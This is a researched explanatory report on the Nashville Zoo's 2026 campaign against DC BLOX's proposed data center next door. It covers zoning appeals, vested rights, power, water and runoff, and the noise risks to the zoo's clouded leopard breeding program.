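# The Nashville Zoo's fight against the DC BLOX data center

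## The zoo, the site and how Nashville approves buildings

In June 2026 the Nashville Zoo began a public campaign to stop DC BLOX, an Atlanta company, from building a data center next door. More than half a million people signed the zoo's petition. The city wrote new zoning rules for data centers, froze permits and voted to take the land, while DC BLOX bought the site and sued in federal court. On December 3, 2026 the city's Board of Zoning Appeals decided that the project must meet the new rules, which do not allow it on that site. DC BLOX can still appeal to a court.

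### The zoo and the business park beside it

The Nashville Zoo at Grassmere opened in 1991 in neighboring Cheatham County. It took over the 188-acre Grassmere property, six miles south of downtown Nashville, and reopened there in 1997, according to TN Vacation's *Nashville Zoo Welcomes Kids of All Ages*, a page on the state's tourism site. The local television station NewsChannel 5 put the zoo's 2025 attendance at 1.4 million. The zoo is preparing a $65 million exhibit on Indonesia with orangutans, tree kangaroos and clouded leopards. Its chief executive, Rick Schwartz, calls the exhibit the largest project in the zoo's history.

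Reports differ on how many animals live at the zoo. The Nashville Zoo gave the number as 3,000 in its petition, and the same figure appears in Schwartz's interview with NewsChannel 5. *Data Center Turned Away From Site Near Nashville Zoo* (Schiavo, 2026) gives 3,700. The counts may differ in what they include, since fish and insects can change a zoo's total considerably, but this is a guess. *Proposed data center near Nashville Zoo sparks heavy pushback* (CBS News, 2026) gives "more than 3,000 animal species", almost certainly a mistake for 3,000 animals.

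Schwartz made the zoo's case on local television and asked the public to join in. By early July the petition had roughly 523,000 signatures, Nashville Scene reported. Butch Spyridon, who chairs the zoo's board of directors, told CoStar that the zoo did not necessarily oppose data centers in general but wanted neighborhoods, schools and zoos off limits. "We are committed to opposing this location for as long as it takes," Spyridon wrote in a statement quoted in CoStar News' *Nashville Zoo opposes building a data center next door to animals*. NewsChannel 5 reported that the board voted unanimously in July to reject a memorandum of understanding (a written statement of terms) that DC BLOX had offered the zoo.

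The disputed land is at 648 Grassmere Park, in a business park that borders the zoo. Praino (2026), in *Nashville Zoo Rejects DC Blox Data Center MOU*, gives its size as 23.49 acres and the purchase price as $23 million. Its two office buildings were once Asurion's headquarters, according to *Nashville Authorizes Eminent Domain for DC BLOX Site Near Zoo*, an article on the data center trade site Baxtel. DC BLOX wants to demolish both buildings and begin with a single-story data center of about 69,000 square feet. Zoo leaders told NewsChannel 5 that they had considered the land for a children's education and conservation center.

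A data center is a building that houses servers, the computers that store, process and send the data people use online, along with storage and network equipment. It runs day and night. The servers give off heat, so the building also needs cooling equipment, and it has diesel generators for power cuts. DC BLOX writes on its page about the Nashville project that it would run the generators only during outages and for brief monthly tests, and that a small on-site team would manage the data center.

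All this makes a data center hard to zone. The building resembles a warehouse but stores no goods. It handles information, as an office does, but few people work there. It also passes data along a network, much as a telephone exchange passes calls. People in Nashville argued for each of these comparisons, and the choice between them had legal consequences.

DC BLOX has argued that the site already has a data center. The company says it occupies part of one of the two office buildings, and that the city had previously permitted one to operate there. Baxtel accepts the company's statement but found no public information on how much power the existing facility uses, and nothing to identify it as a commercial data center in its own right. It calls the property a former corporate campus with some data center functions. The existing facility may have been little more than a headquarters' server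 room, which would make it a weak precedent for a building that would be used only as a data center and draw 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity.

### From zoning district to building permit

Nashville and Davidson County share a single government, known as Metro. Mayor Freddie O'Connell heads it, and the elected Metro Council passes its laws, including zoning laws. A bill must pass three council votes, called readings. The Metro Planning Commission also reviews zoning bills and makes recommendations.

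Council member Rollin Horton, who represents District 20, wrote the bill that became Nashville's first set of rules for data centers. Council member Courtney Johnston, whose south Nashville district contains the zoo, opposed the DC BLOX project and proposed a moratorium, a temporary halt on permits, while the city worked out its rules. She did not want to ban data centers from the county altogether. "That's not reality," she said of a ban in Axios' *Opposition to data center near Nashville Zoo grows as city plays catch-up*.

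On June 2, Horton's bill passed a voice vote and went back to the Planning Commission, according to Flynn in *Data Centers & Planning Commission*, a local newsletter. Johnston had filed her moratorium bill late, so under council protocol two members' objections kept it from being heard that night. Both ideas came back in July, when residents spoke for seven hours at a public hearing, according to Akers (2026) in *Metro Council Moves Forward With Crackdown on Data Centers*.

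O'Connell backed the rules and the moratorium. His office knew of the project before the public did. Its economic development staff met DC BLOX in February and again in March, when they declined to offer the company incentives, a mayoral spokesperson told the Nashville Post in an account Nashville Scene also carried. At the end of June, O'Connell filed legislation to halt the project, the television station KEYT reported in a CNN story. He wanted Metro to take the site by eminent domain, which lets a government take private land for public use if it compensates the owner. The council approved this 27 to 5, according to CoStar News' *Nashville uses eminent domain to block data center near zoo* (2026).

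Nashville's zoning map places each piece of land in a district, and the zoning code lists the uses that each district allows. A project that fits the existing zoning needs approval only from Metro's staff, not from the council. The Grassmere site lies in an Industrial Warehouse District, which allows warehouses and offices.

Metro's zoning administrator then decides which of the code's use categories the building belongs to, based on the applicant's description. If the district allows that category, the applicant can seek a building permit, for which the plans must also meet Metro's other requirements. A large project needs several permits. DC BLOX needed one to demolish the old offices and another to build, and it applied for some of its permits before it owned the land. According to permit records described in NewsChannel 5's *Nashville Zoo launches petition opposing proposed data center*,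 the proposed building would be 69,220 square feet.

The second step had no obvious answer for a data center because Nashville's code had no category for one until July 2026. Horton told Axios that Metro had no rules or restrictions on them. The zoning administrator therefore had to use a category written for other kinds of buildings. Axios reported in June that the administrator chose "office". By December, the Board of Zoning Appeals agenda listed the proposed use as a warehouse, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Zoo Data Center Fight Heads to Zoning Appeals Hearing* (2026). It is unclear whether the administrator changed the category in between. The category made little difference to DC BLOX because the district allows both uses.

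Anyone can challenge such a decision by the zoning administrator before Metro's Board of Zoning Appeals. Johnston did so in June, through what Axios calls a rarely used "item A" challenge. She argued that, with no data center category in the code, the building belonged under telecommunications facilities. The zoo filed its own appeal on June 9. Axios and The Nashville Focal both describe a dispute over how the administrator had classified the building. CoStar describes the zoo's filing as an appeal against a rezoning of the land from office to industrial, but that looks like a misunderstanding, since rezoning is up to the council.

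The two appeals to the board were about whether the administrator had put the building in the right category and applied the right set of rules, not whether a data center beside a zoo was a good idea. The losing side can take the case to chancery court, a Tennessee trial court.

### What a vested right is

The hardest legal question in the dispute is which set of rules applies. A city may change its zoning while a developer is partway through the permit process. A vested right protects the developer from rules that the city adopts after a certain point in that process.

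Suppose a baker owns a corner lot where the zoning allows bakeries. She applies for a building permit in March, and the city approves it in May. In June the council passes a rule that bakeries must stand at least half a mile from any school, and there is a school across the street. Her right to build had vested by May at the latest, so she can still go ahead. If the council had voted in April instead, while her application was pending, she could build if the right vests when she files, but not if it vests only when the city approves the permit, even though the rules allowed her plan when she applied.

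DC BLOX had applied for permits earlier in the year, and at a Planning Commission meeting on June 25 it claimed that its rights had already vested. The zoo's spokesperson, Leah Trice, called that "simply untrue". She told the Nashville Post that the sale of the land had not closed and that Metro had not yet approved most of the permits. She cited section 13-4-310 of the Tennessee Code, under which, she said, a right vests when the local government approves a development plan or building permit, not when the developer files for one.

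Trice was speaking for one side, and DC BLOX had grounds to dispute her. The zoning administrator had ruled that a data center was an acceptable use under the zoning in force when the company applied, and its lawyers cited that ruling in the federal lawsuit, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). Metro's codes department had also said that the application was complete, which matters if protection can start with the application. Akers reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* that the court had largely dismissed the lawsuit by early October.

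The date of vesting mattered because the old and new rules lead to opposite results. The administrator had already accepted the use under the old rules. The new rules, as Horton explained them, keep this type of data center at least half a mile from the zoo, and the site is next door. In December the board sided with the zoo and found that DC BLOX had no vested right to build under the old rules, according to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026).

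### Timeline, March to December 2026

The dates for the moratorium and the filing of the lawsuit come from a report in Nashville Scene on the company's suit.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | The mayor's economic development office meets DC BLOX for the second time and declines to offer incentives | Nashville Scene |
| May 20 | Official announcement of the project | Nashville Scene |
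| June 2 | Horton's bill advances in the Metro Council; two members block Johnston's moratorium bill | Flynn |
| June 3 | The zoo creates its petition | NewsChannel 5 |
| June 9 | The zoo files its zoning appeal | CoStar News |
| June 11 | Residents pack a city hearing on the project | CBS News |
| June 25 | DC BLOX claims a vested right at a Planning Commission meeting | Nashville Scene |
| End of June | O'Connell files legislation to take the site | KEYT |
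| July 6 | Scheduled closing date for the sale of the site to DC BLOX | Nashville Scene |
| July 7 | The Metro Council holds a seven-hour public hearing | Akers |
| July 21 | The council passes the new data center rules and a moratorium until December 1 | Nashville Scene |
| July 23 | The zoo's board rejects the memorandum of understanding | Praino |
| August 5 | The council approves the use of eminent domain, 27–5 | CoStar News |
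| August 11 | DC BLOX sues Metro in federal court | Nashville Scene |
| By October 7 | A federal judge dismisses most of the lawsuit | Akers |
| December 1 | The moratorium ends | Nashville Scene |
| December 3 | The Board of Zoning Appeals rules that the project must meet the new rules | The Nashville Focal |

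## The proposed data center and its demands on power, water and land

DC BLOX describes a 10 MW, 69,200-square-foot building on its website, which would make it a little larger than a football field. Concrete walls and planted buffers would separate it from the zoo. The permit filings that alarmed people in June were for a much larger project, and much of the argument over power and water arose because the two sides were talking about projects of different sizes.

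### One building or a campus

The public permit documents described a 1.6-acre data center, which matches the company's figure. They also included two more buildings and an electrical substation, for a total of at least 50 MW, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nashville Zoo data center faces stark opposition from community* (2026). Data Center Map's *DC BLOX Nashville Campus*, an industry directory entry, lists two buildings instead of three. It also lists the substation at about 72,000 square feet, which would make it larger than the first data center.

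Nobody seems to have had a firm figure for the size of the later buildings. *America's AI hunger has reached the Nashville Zoo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported a second building of 261,000 square feet, which would bring the total to about 330,000. The zoo put the whole facility at just over 202,000 square feet in a statement that NewsChannel 5 published. The two totals can't both be right unless they come from different versions of the plan.

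The power figures are more consistent. According to Praino, the zoo described a 10 MW first building and a 40 MW expansion, which add up to the 50 MW reported in the press. DC BLOX told the public radio station WPLN that it had signed an agreement with Nashville Electric Service (NES), the city's power utility, for 15 MW for the first building, out of 50 MW planned for two.

The 10 MW figure probably covers only the power that reaches the servers, which is what data center companies often quote, while the 15 MW figure also includes cooling. Figures for DC BLOX's campus in Conyers, Georgia, show a similar gap. CommercialSearch's *DC BLOX to Build 750 KSF Data Center Campus in Atlanta Suburb* gives a capacity of 216 MW, but Commercial Property Executive gives 120 MW of "critical IT power" for Project River, which appears to be the same campus. The extra 5 MW in Nashville could also be spare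 capacity.

NES had also studied a larger request from DC BLOX, for up to 100 MW added in steps over eight years, according to a record that the Tennessean newspaper obtained. The company told WPLN that this was an older request and that such figures typically change during planning. Mayor O'Connell said he had "no idea" that the company had considered 100 MW.

DC BLOX's public plans for the data center shrank over the summer. On June 8, *Proposed Data Center Near Zoo Could Be Larger Than Initially Reported* (Akers, 2026) drew attention to the larger version of the project. By July 7, the company was offering to reduce the project and perhaps move the building elsewhere on the site, and later that month it offered to drop the 40 MW expansion. In August, the trade site Baxtel found only the 10 MW building in the company's public materials but still listed two phases.

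The zoo rejected the July offer, so it has no agreement that holds DC BLOX to the smaller version. The company's website still labels its drawing "Building 1". According to Nelson's *DC BLOX to Develop 68-Acre Data Center Campus in Metro Atlanta*, the company's Conyers campus was also due to begin with 10 MW, with room to grow to 120 MW. But WPLN found that the company had downsized or canceled some projects in other cities and enlarged others. DC BLOX seems to have been seeking permission for a 10 MW building while keeping open the option of a 50 MW campus.

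Metro received construction floor plans for the first building on July 17. In a letter quoted in Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026), zoning administrator Joel Hargis described their contents as "overwhelmingly warehouse storage for computers", with some small office areas. Because of the plans, he changed the building's category from office to warehouse.

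### The "mega AI data center" label

*Nashville Zoo leads fight against mega AI data center* (Hale, 2026) and ABC News's *Residents fight to keep AI data center campus away from Nashville Zoo* (McCarthy, 2026) both describe the project as an AI data center, though only Hale's headline calls it "mega." The zoo encouraged this description by calling DC BLOX an "AI company" in a statement that the news site Good Good Good published.

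A DC BLOX spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the building would be a "digital connectivity hub". In such a building, networks connect to one another and companies keep data close to the people who use it. The company says it will not be an "AI factory", an industry term for a large data center built for AI. Hauser, who covered the June planning hearing for NewsChannel 5, reported that most of the building's capacity would go to network and data communications.

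The proposed Nashville data center is too small to be called "mega". The industry calls very large data centers "hyperscale", which a Connecticut General Assembly research report (2025) defined as at least 5,000 servers and more than 100 MW. The first Nashville building would have 10 MW and the full campus 50 MW. In February 2026 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that generates nearly all of the state's electricity, approved up to 300 MW for Elon Musk's AI company xAI in Memphis. WPLN reported that with a third facility that Musk plans, the xAI sites could need 2,000 MW, or 40 times the power of the whole Nashville campus.

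DC BLOX designed its Conyers campus for hyperscale customers, and it covers 750,000 square feet, almost 11 times the floor area of the Nashville building. The company also builds network hubs of roughly the Nashville building's size. On a podcast by the law firm Troutman, DC BLOX's Jeff Uphues described its station for undersea internet cables in Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, as about 80,000 square feet and 14 MW.

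The "AI" part is harder to rule out. An AI data center may differ from an ordinary one mainly in its hardware, using graphics processors (GPUs) in place of conventional ones, and the size of the Nashville building would not prevent their use. Project River, which Commercial Property Executive described as ready for dense AI computing, has 12 computer halls of 10 MW each, or 62,500 square feet of building for every 10 MW. The Nashville building would have nearly the same ratio, with 69,200 square feet for its 10 MW.

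DC BLOX rents space to other companies, and tenants in that business usually bring their own servers. If each AI chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling, 10 MW would run roughly 5,000 to 6,700 of them. That is far too few to train a leading model but plenty to run finished models for customers. Heat would be the main physical obstacle. The most powerful AI servers need liquid cooling, and in July DC BLOX had not yet chosen a cooling system for Nashville. One of its two options used no water, which might make the densest AI equipment harder to install.

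Only a lease term, a permit condition or a contract would reliably keep AI out of the data center. In its July 7 press release, DC BLOX (2026) stated that the facility "will not function as an AI data center". The release also listed commitments the company was willing to make contractually binding, on matters such as sound, exhaust, water and power, but a ban on AI was not among them. WPLN found an older company web page that described some of the company's designs as "AI-ready". None of this shows that DC BLOX was misleading anyone about its plans, but a statement of intent would not bind a future tenant.

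Whether the data center runs AI probably matters less to the zoo than the headlines suggest. A megawatt of servers gives off the same heat and needs similar cooling whether it streams videos or runs chatbots. The AI label may have mattered more for the petition, since people who dislike AI had a second reason to sign.

### Electricity and the bills of other customers

A 10 MW building running at full power all year would use 87,600 megawatt-hours of electricity (10 MW × 8,760 hours), and a 50 MW campus would use 438,000. The equivalent number of households depends on how much electricity a household uses, and published comparisons differ a good deal.

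TVA's method, as WPLN applied it, equates 2,000 MW with a million homes, or 500 homes per megawatt. *Tennessee bill gives data centers ability to self-power with limited regulation* (Stephenson, 2026) cites a congressional report that equates 100 MW with 80,000 US households, or 800 per megawatt. TVA's figure is probably better for Nashville, where many homes use electricity for heating as well as air conditioning.

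| Load | What it refers to | Use in a year at full power | Households, TVA method | Households, congressional report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | First building, on the company's website | 87,600 MWh | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| 15 MW | First building, in the agreement with NES | 131,400 MWh | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| 50 MW | Full campus | 438,000 MWh | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| 100 MW | Older request to NES | 876,000 MWh | 50,000 | 80,000 |
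| 300 MW | xAI's approved supply from TVA | 2,628,000 MWh | 150,000 | 240,000 |

These are upper limits, because a data center rarely draws its full capacity all the time. The zoo said that 50 MW could power up to 50,000 homes. That is twice the number TVA's method gives, and it assumes that DC BLOX will build the whole campus, which the company has not yet decided to do.

The zoo's main worry about electricity was the reliability of the local supply. It told NewsChannel 5 that the area has frequent outages and that the zoo lost power for nearly three days during an ice storm in February. It argued that adding another large customer to a poor grid could be catastrophic for the animals. DC BLOX replied that it would pay for all the power infrastructure the site needs, which addresses cost but not reliability.

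The ice storm is weak evidence for the zoo's case, though, because ice usually cuts power by bringing down lines and branches, however much electricity the neighbors use. NES also studies every large request to see whether it needs a new substation or new lines, and this project included a substation. It matters more whether the local equipment could meet peak demand on the coldest mornings and hottest afternoons. Outsiders have little information to judge that, because NES did not directly answer WPLN's questions about the size of the facilities or the substation's capacity.

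Electric bills could rise in two ways. NES might charge other customers for some of the money it spends on lines and substations. TVA might also build power plants for data centers and charge all its customers more. The second risk comes much more from the industry as a whole than from this building. TVA's system can support about 38,000 MW, and even the full Nashville campus would use only 0.13% of that. By July 2025, data center companies had asked TVA for 11,000 MW.

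TVA would take a financial risk by building for that demand, because the data centers could close early or never open. Maggie Shober of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy told WPLN that the system works financially only if they open at the planned size and stay. ThinkTennessee, a research group, found that electricity costs had risen alongside new data centers in the state, but its research director said this was "not a cause-and-effect relationship".

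Evidence from elsewhere suggests that data centers raise household electricity prices only slightly on average. A briefing for the Utah Legislature cites a finding that residential prices rise 0.65% when a utility's data center capacity doubles. By Baxtel's count, the full 50 MW campus would equal about 30% of the Nashville area's existing and planned data center capacity, and 10 MW would equal about 6%. If the same pattern held in Nashville, the full campus would add perhaps a quarter of a percent to household bills. That estimate is rough, and an average from other places is weak evidence of who would pay for a particular substation.

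### What HB1847 covers

DC BLOX tells Nashville residents on its website that state law already protects them, citing HB1847, which it calls the Data Center Cost Responsibility Act. The company says the act makes data center operators pay the full cost of the utility infrastructure they need and bars utilities, including NES, from raising other customers' rates because of a data center's demand.

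As first introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 1847* (2026) covered any building that mainly held computing equipment, whatever its size. An amendment then replaced the entire text with a narrower law. Under the new text, a building counts as a data center only if its projected peak demand is at least 50 MW during its first three years. The amendment also removed the general ban on raising other customers' rates and those customers' right to complain to a regulator.

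The governor signed the bill on May 7, according to BillTrack50's *TN HB1847* (2026). WKRN's *New Tennessee law requires data centers to pay for their own electricity* also gives the 50 MW threshold. BillTrack50's summary still describes the bill as introduced, so DC BLOX may have made an easy mistake.

The first Nashville building, at 10 or 15 MW, is well below the threshold. Even the 50 MW campus would probably not be covered, because the definition applies to "a building" and the plan split the load between at least two. The act also exempts facilities owned or operated by telecommunications and internet providers if they mainly support the providers' networks. DC BLOX sells network services, so it would have a stronger case for this exemption if the building is mainly a connectivity hub, as the company describes it.

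The act forbids a utility to pay for the lines, substations and other electrical equipment built to serve the large data centers it covers. Stephenson and Wadhwani (2026), in *Lee signs onto Trump data center cost protection pledge*, summarize the exceptions as upgrades that benefit other customers or follow the normal rules for large customers. The act's text is somewhat stricter on upgrades that benefit other customers. A utility must meet four conditions, one of which limits the exception to repairing, maintaining or replacing equipment that somebody else originally paid for. A separate clause allows a utility to reimburse a data center under the utility's standard policies, provided that this does not raise existing customers' rates.

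Two other gaps look more important. The act's definition of infrastructure leaves out power plants, the main expense in Shober's scenario, and TVA's terms and rates prevail wherever the act conflicts with them. TVA was planning to bring a special rate for large customers, such as data centers, to its board in August. That rate could affect household bills more than HB1847 would.

Nashville customers would therefore depend on a promise from DC BLOX. In a July 7 press release, the company offered to fund all the power infrastructure and utility upgrades the building needs, which is more than the act requires for a building of this size. DC BLOX said it would put this commitment in a contract, but the press release is not itself a contract, and the zoo turned down the memorandum that followed. An agreement with NES would be the natural place for such a term.

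### Water and diesel

Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating water, which they must keep replacing. The zoo cited an estimate that data centers nationwide used about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. A closed loop circulates the same water through sealed pipes, carrying heat from the equipment to machinery outside that releases it. DC BLOX said it would use either a closed loop or an air-cooled system with no water. The company told Hauser it would draw about 200,000 gallons once and then reuse them.

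That is slightly less than two American households use in a year, at 300 gallons a day each. Stephenson cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100 MW data center could use as much water as 2,600 households. At the same rate, a 10 MW data center could use as much as 260 households.

The zoo replied, correctly, that a closed loop still needs water for flushing and refreshing over time. DC BLOX claims on its website that the system never needs topping up or draining, which is probably too strong, since real systems leak a little and need maintenance. But even if the company replaced all the water every year, it would use a tiny fraction of what an evaporative system uses. DC BLOX also promised to use less water than the office building now on the site.

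The zoo's more convincing concern was that a later expansion might abandon the closed loop, and that heavy water use could then lower the water pressure at the zoo. Only a binding limit would rule that out. Closed loops and air cooling also generally need more electricity and more fans than evaporative cooling, and the fans make noise.

DC BLOX promised "no onsite power generation", which must mean no regular generation, since diesel backup generators were always part of the plan. By contrast, xAI's first Memphis site initially ran on about 30 gas turbines. In July, DC BLOX promised to fit the backup generators with the highest grade of exhaust treatment for soot and to schedule their monthly tests around the zoo's requests.

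How much the backup generators would run depends on how often the power fails, so the zoo's complaint about outages helps its case. A three-day outage like the one in February could mean about 72 hours of diesel exhaust next door. Data center generators often produce 2 or 3 MW each, so a building that draws 10 to 15 MW might need between four and eight, plus spares. The soot treatment would help, but diesel engines also emit nitrogen oxides, and the July promise covers only particulates. Local and federal air quality rules would apply in any case.

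DC BLOX also writes that its facilities "will use no hazardous materials". This claim is hard to reconcile with the use of diesel generators, which need fuel on the site. A spill is unlikely, but the site drains toward the zoo.

### Runoff and the Nashville crayfish

Rain that falls on the business park flows into a retention pond at the zoo. The pond holds and filters the water before it reaches nearby streams, one of which is home to the federally protected Nashville crayfish. The zoo has worked to stabilize the crayfish's wild population. It told NewsChannel 5 that the pond was already under strain and that the project threatened to destroy the system.

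DC BLOX replied that runoff would improve, promising new stormwater retention and less paved and roofed surface than the site has now. This is plausible for the first building. The site already holds two office buildings and their parking, while the data center would cover 1.6 acres and the substation about the same, together roughly 14% of the land. Roads and equipment yards would add to that. A single-story second building of 261,000 square feet would take another 6 acres, making the promise harder to keep.

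Construction is the riskier period because demolishing two office buildings and regrading the land would expose bare soil, which heavy rain could wash into the pond and the stream. Sediment can fill the gaps under rocks where crayfish shelter. Builders can control sediment with standard measures such as silt fences and temporary basins, but DC BLOX's July commitments covered the finished site and did not mention construction.

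The crayfish also gives opponents a legal argument. In June, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Southern Environmental Law Center warned DC BLOX in a letter that it would be liable if habitat changes significantly disrupted the behavior of endangered species nearby, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. To win with this argument, opponents would need evidence that the project would harm the stream, and a risk that ordinary erosion control can manage would probably not be enough.

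### What the city would gain

DC BLOX estimates the investment in the project at more than $380 million. For a 10 MW building, that is more than $38 million per megawatt, while data center construction often costs something like $10 million to $15 million per megawatt before anyone installs the servers. The estimate may therefore include tenants' computers, or it may date from the plan for a 50 MW campus. If it dates from the campus plan, the company is presenting the economic benefits of the larger project alongside the environmental effects of the 10 MW building.

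The company's strongest argument is tax revenue. A building full of expensive equipment can generate a lot of property tax while adding no schoolchildren and little traffic. DC BLOX promises "significant" revenue for the county and claims that nearly all of it would be available for other needs. But it gives no dollar amount, so the council could not easily compare the benefit with the tax from an office or warehouse on the same land.

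DC BLOX expects to employ hundreds of construction workers at the peak and a small permanent team. It cites research by the real estate firm CBRE for the claim that each data center job creates 7.4 more elsewhere in the economy. The multiplier is high partly because data centers spend so much while employing so few people. DC BLOX does not say how large the permanent team would be or how many of the additional jobs would be in Nashville. According to the Utah Legislature's briefing, 23 states require data centers to create new jobs in return for incentives, with minimums ranging from 5 in Maryland to 100 in Massachusetts.

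DC BLOX also argues that Middle Tennessee needs more digital infrastructure because its population has grown fast. That may be true, although Stephenson cites a count of 25 data centers already operating or under construction in the Nashville area in April. Regional demand is a reason to build somewhere around Nashville, but not specifically beside the zoo.

The zoo wanted to use the property for an education and conservation center, so it had an interest in the land apart from the animals' welfare. According to a headline in *Nashville Zoo pushes back on 1.6-acre data center build near animal habitats* (Ferreira, 2026), the zoo said it "planned" to use the lot this way. The zoo did not own the land, so "hoped", the word in NewsChannel 5's report, is probably more accurate. In July, DC BLOX offered the zoo part of the site, along with a smaller project, but the board refused, so the land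 was probably not its main reason for fighting.

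## Noise, light and the zoo's animals

The zoo's main objection was that a data center next door would produce noise and light day and night, which could distress its animals and stop some of them from breeding. *Nashville Zoo becomes new front against data centers* (Klawans, 2026) reports zoo officials as saying the building would be about 50 yards from the zoo's boundary. The technology news site The Next Web gives the distance as 50 yards from the animal enclosures, which is probably a mistake.

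The zoo worried most about its clouded leopards. Leah Trice told Schiavo (2026), in *Nashville Zoo Proving a Beast of an Opponent for Data Center*, that the site's property line is 320 feet from the leopards' breeding facilities. A building 50 yards inside that line would be about 470 feet from those facilities.

In its June statement, published by Good Good Good, the zoo blamed the constant noise on "cooling systems and generators". Only the cooling noise would be constant, because the diesel generators would run just for tests and power cuts.

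### The clouded leopard program

The clouded leopard is a forest cat from Southeast Asia that weighs about 30 pounds as an adult. Researchers estimate that around 10,000 remain in the wild, according to Nashville Zoo's *Clouded Leopard Conservation*. News reports call the species both "vulnerable", which is its status on the international list of threatened species, and "endangered", which is its status under US law.

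On March 18, 2026, a female named Jewels gave birth to the zoo's 50th clouded leopard cub since 1991, according to Rutherford Source's *Nashville Zoo Welcomes 50th Clouded Leopard Cub* (2026). The cub was the first clouded leopard born that year at any zoo accredited by the Association of Zoos and Aquariums. A second female cub, Mayuree, was born by the end of June, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. No other US institution bred the species successfully that season, according to Bragg's *The Nashville Zoo has become an unlikely battleground in America's data center race*.

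AZA zoos hold only 64 clouded leopards. Nashville has had 50 births over 35 years, but many of those cats must have died by now, so Good Good Good is wrong to credit the zoo with "producing 50 of" the current 64. Because the population is so small, losing a few breeding seasons at Nashville, the most productive zoo, would matter.

Clouded leopards are hard to breed for reasons that have little to do with noise. WPLN reported that males are much larger than females and can be aggressive, that mothers sometimes neglect or harm their cubs, and that females are fertile only briefly. The Smithsonian biologist Adrienne Crosier said in Smithsonian Magazine's *'Rare' Clouded Leopard Kitten Born at the Oklahoma City Zoo* that zoos used to see "a lot of injuries and even deaths of females" when they introduced adult pairs.

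Nashville's keepers deal with both dangers by raising every cub by hand. This protects the cubs from their mothers, gets a nervous species used to people, and lets keepers pair males and females while they are young, which makes later attacks less likely. The zoo also uses artificial insemination. Rick Schwartz and the Smithsonian scientist JoGayle Howard carried out the first successful procedure on a clouded leopard there in 1992. In 2017 a cub named Niran was born at the zoo from frozen and thawed semen. She later mated naturally and had a cub.

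The breeding facility is off exhibit, away from the crowds, according to Clarksville Online's *Nashville Zoo Announces Births of Three Clouded Leopards*. The zoo writes that disturbing sounds and sights raise clouded leopards' stress during breeding. Zoo officials told Bragg that constant noise and vibration could interfere with reproduction.

Some parts of the program look fairly robust to noise. Once keepers have taken a cub to the nursery, a mother upset by a hum could not neglect it, and pairs that grew up together would still know each other. Mating and pregnancy are more vulnerable. A stressed female might not come into heat or might refuse the male, and keepers have only a short time to try again.

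### What research supports the zoo's claim

The Center for Biological Diversity's *Environmental Concerns With Respect to Proposed Grassmere Park Data Center* (2026), a June 25 letter to DC BLOX, is the most detailed public case for the zoo's claim. The Southern Environmental Law Center also signed the letter. The two groups cite research on data center noise and on how noise affects animals, but no study of animals living near a data center.

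Their closest evidence comes from a 2015 interview with Janine Brown of the Smithsonian, which they cite for the finding that captive clouded leopards suffer stress and breed poorly when people disturb them a lot or keep them in unsuitable enclosures. The species and outcome are relevant, but disturbance by people is different from a hum beyond a wall. A cat may react to a stranger at the fence because it sees a threat, and it wouldn't see a distant fan.

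The groups also cite a 2024 paper by Laura Shipp and colleagues, which describes clouded leopards as "notoriously difficult to manage under human care". The paper, which is not a study of noise, reports on one female whose estrogen and stress hormones rose and fell together. If this pattern is common, it would complicate any future test at the zoo, because a high stress hormone reading might just mean that a female was fertile.

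For mammals in general, the groups rely on a review by Graeme Shannon and colleagues of two decades of research on noise and wildlife. According to the groups, the review found that industrial noise can reduce reproductive efficiency and increase physiological stress. This finding is the best match for a data center's cooling equipment because industrial noise is often continuous. But the review covers many species and settings, so it can't establish the noise level at which a captive cat 320 feet from a property line would begin to suffer.

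The groups list five endangered primates at the zoo that noise might also affect: white-cheeked gibbons, siamangs and three kinds of lemur. They cite research on how gibbons respond to chainsaws and on how noisy people affect where city monkeys live. Chainsaws are a poor stand-in for a data center's hum because they are loud and irregular, and they signal that people are nearby. But zoo animals can't move somewhere quieter the way wild monkeys can.

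The letter gives no decibel levels from these studies, so readers can't compare them with DC BLOX's proposed noise levels. Nobody appears to have measured stress or breeding in animals living beside a data center. Neil Carter, who studies the environment at the University of Michigan, told Bragg that there was almost no data on sensory pollution from data centers, which made the effects hard to predict with confidence.

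If a steady sound never leads to anything, animals often get used to it more easily than to sudden bangs. But a steady sound gives them no quiet hours and can mask the calls they use to find or warn each other. Heather Kostick of the University of Pennsylvania told Bragg that a low hum affects animals that communicate at low frequencies, such as cassowaries.

The zoo's history is some evidence that the leopards tolerate a certain amount of noise. They have bred for years in a city zoo beside a business park whose office buildings must have had cooling equipment, and part of one building housed a small data center. Rick Schwartz called the comparison with that data center misleading because it was much smaller. He is right that it can't show a 10 MW building would be harmless, but the leopards' history does suggest that nearby machinery alone doesn't stop them from breeding, and that the level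 of noise matters.

Each side used the lack of research to support its position. DC BLOX argued that there was no evidence of harm, while the zoo's board wanted evidence of safety before anyone built. The zoo's position is easier to defend for this site, since the company could build elsewhere and a mistake would mostly harm the zoo. But no developer could prove in advance that a building would have no effect on 3,000 animals, so a strict version of the zoo's standard would rule out almost any industrial neighbor.

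### What DC BLOX offered

Besides the concrete walls and planted buffers, DC BLOX offers on its project page to contractually limit sound at the property line to 65 dB(A), measured in decibels weighted to match human hearing. The company says current zoning sets a limit of 85 dB(A) for the site, but it does not cite the rule.

Decibels are logarithmic, so every increase of 10 means ten times the sound power, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. A site at 65 dB(A) would emit a hundredth of the sound power of the same site at 85 dB(A) and would seem about a quarter as loud.

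Whether 65 is quiet depends on the time of day. MTAS, a University of Tennessee service that advises the state's local governments, has a sample noise ordinance with these limits at the property line:

| District | Day, dB(A) | Night, dB(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Residential | 55 | 50 |
| Commercial | 65 | 55 |
| Industrial | 80 | 75 |

The company's offer is far stricter than the sample limits for industrial land. It equals the daytime limit for a commercial district but exceeds the nighttime limit by 10 decibels, and a data center would still be running at night. The sample limits are not Nashville's law and have no category for zoos.

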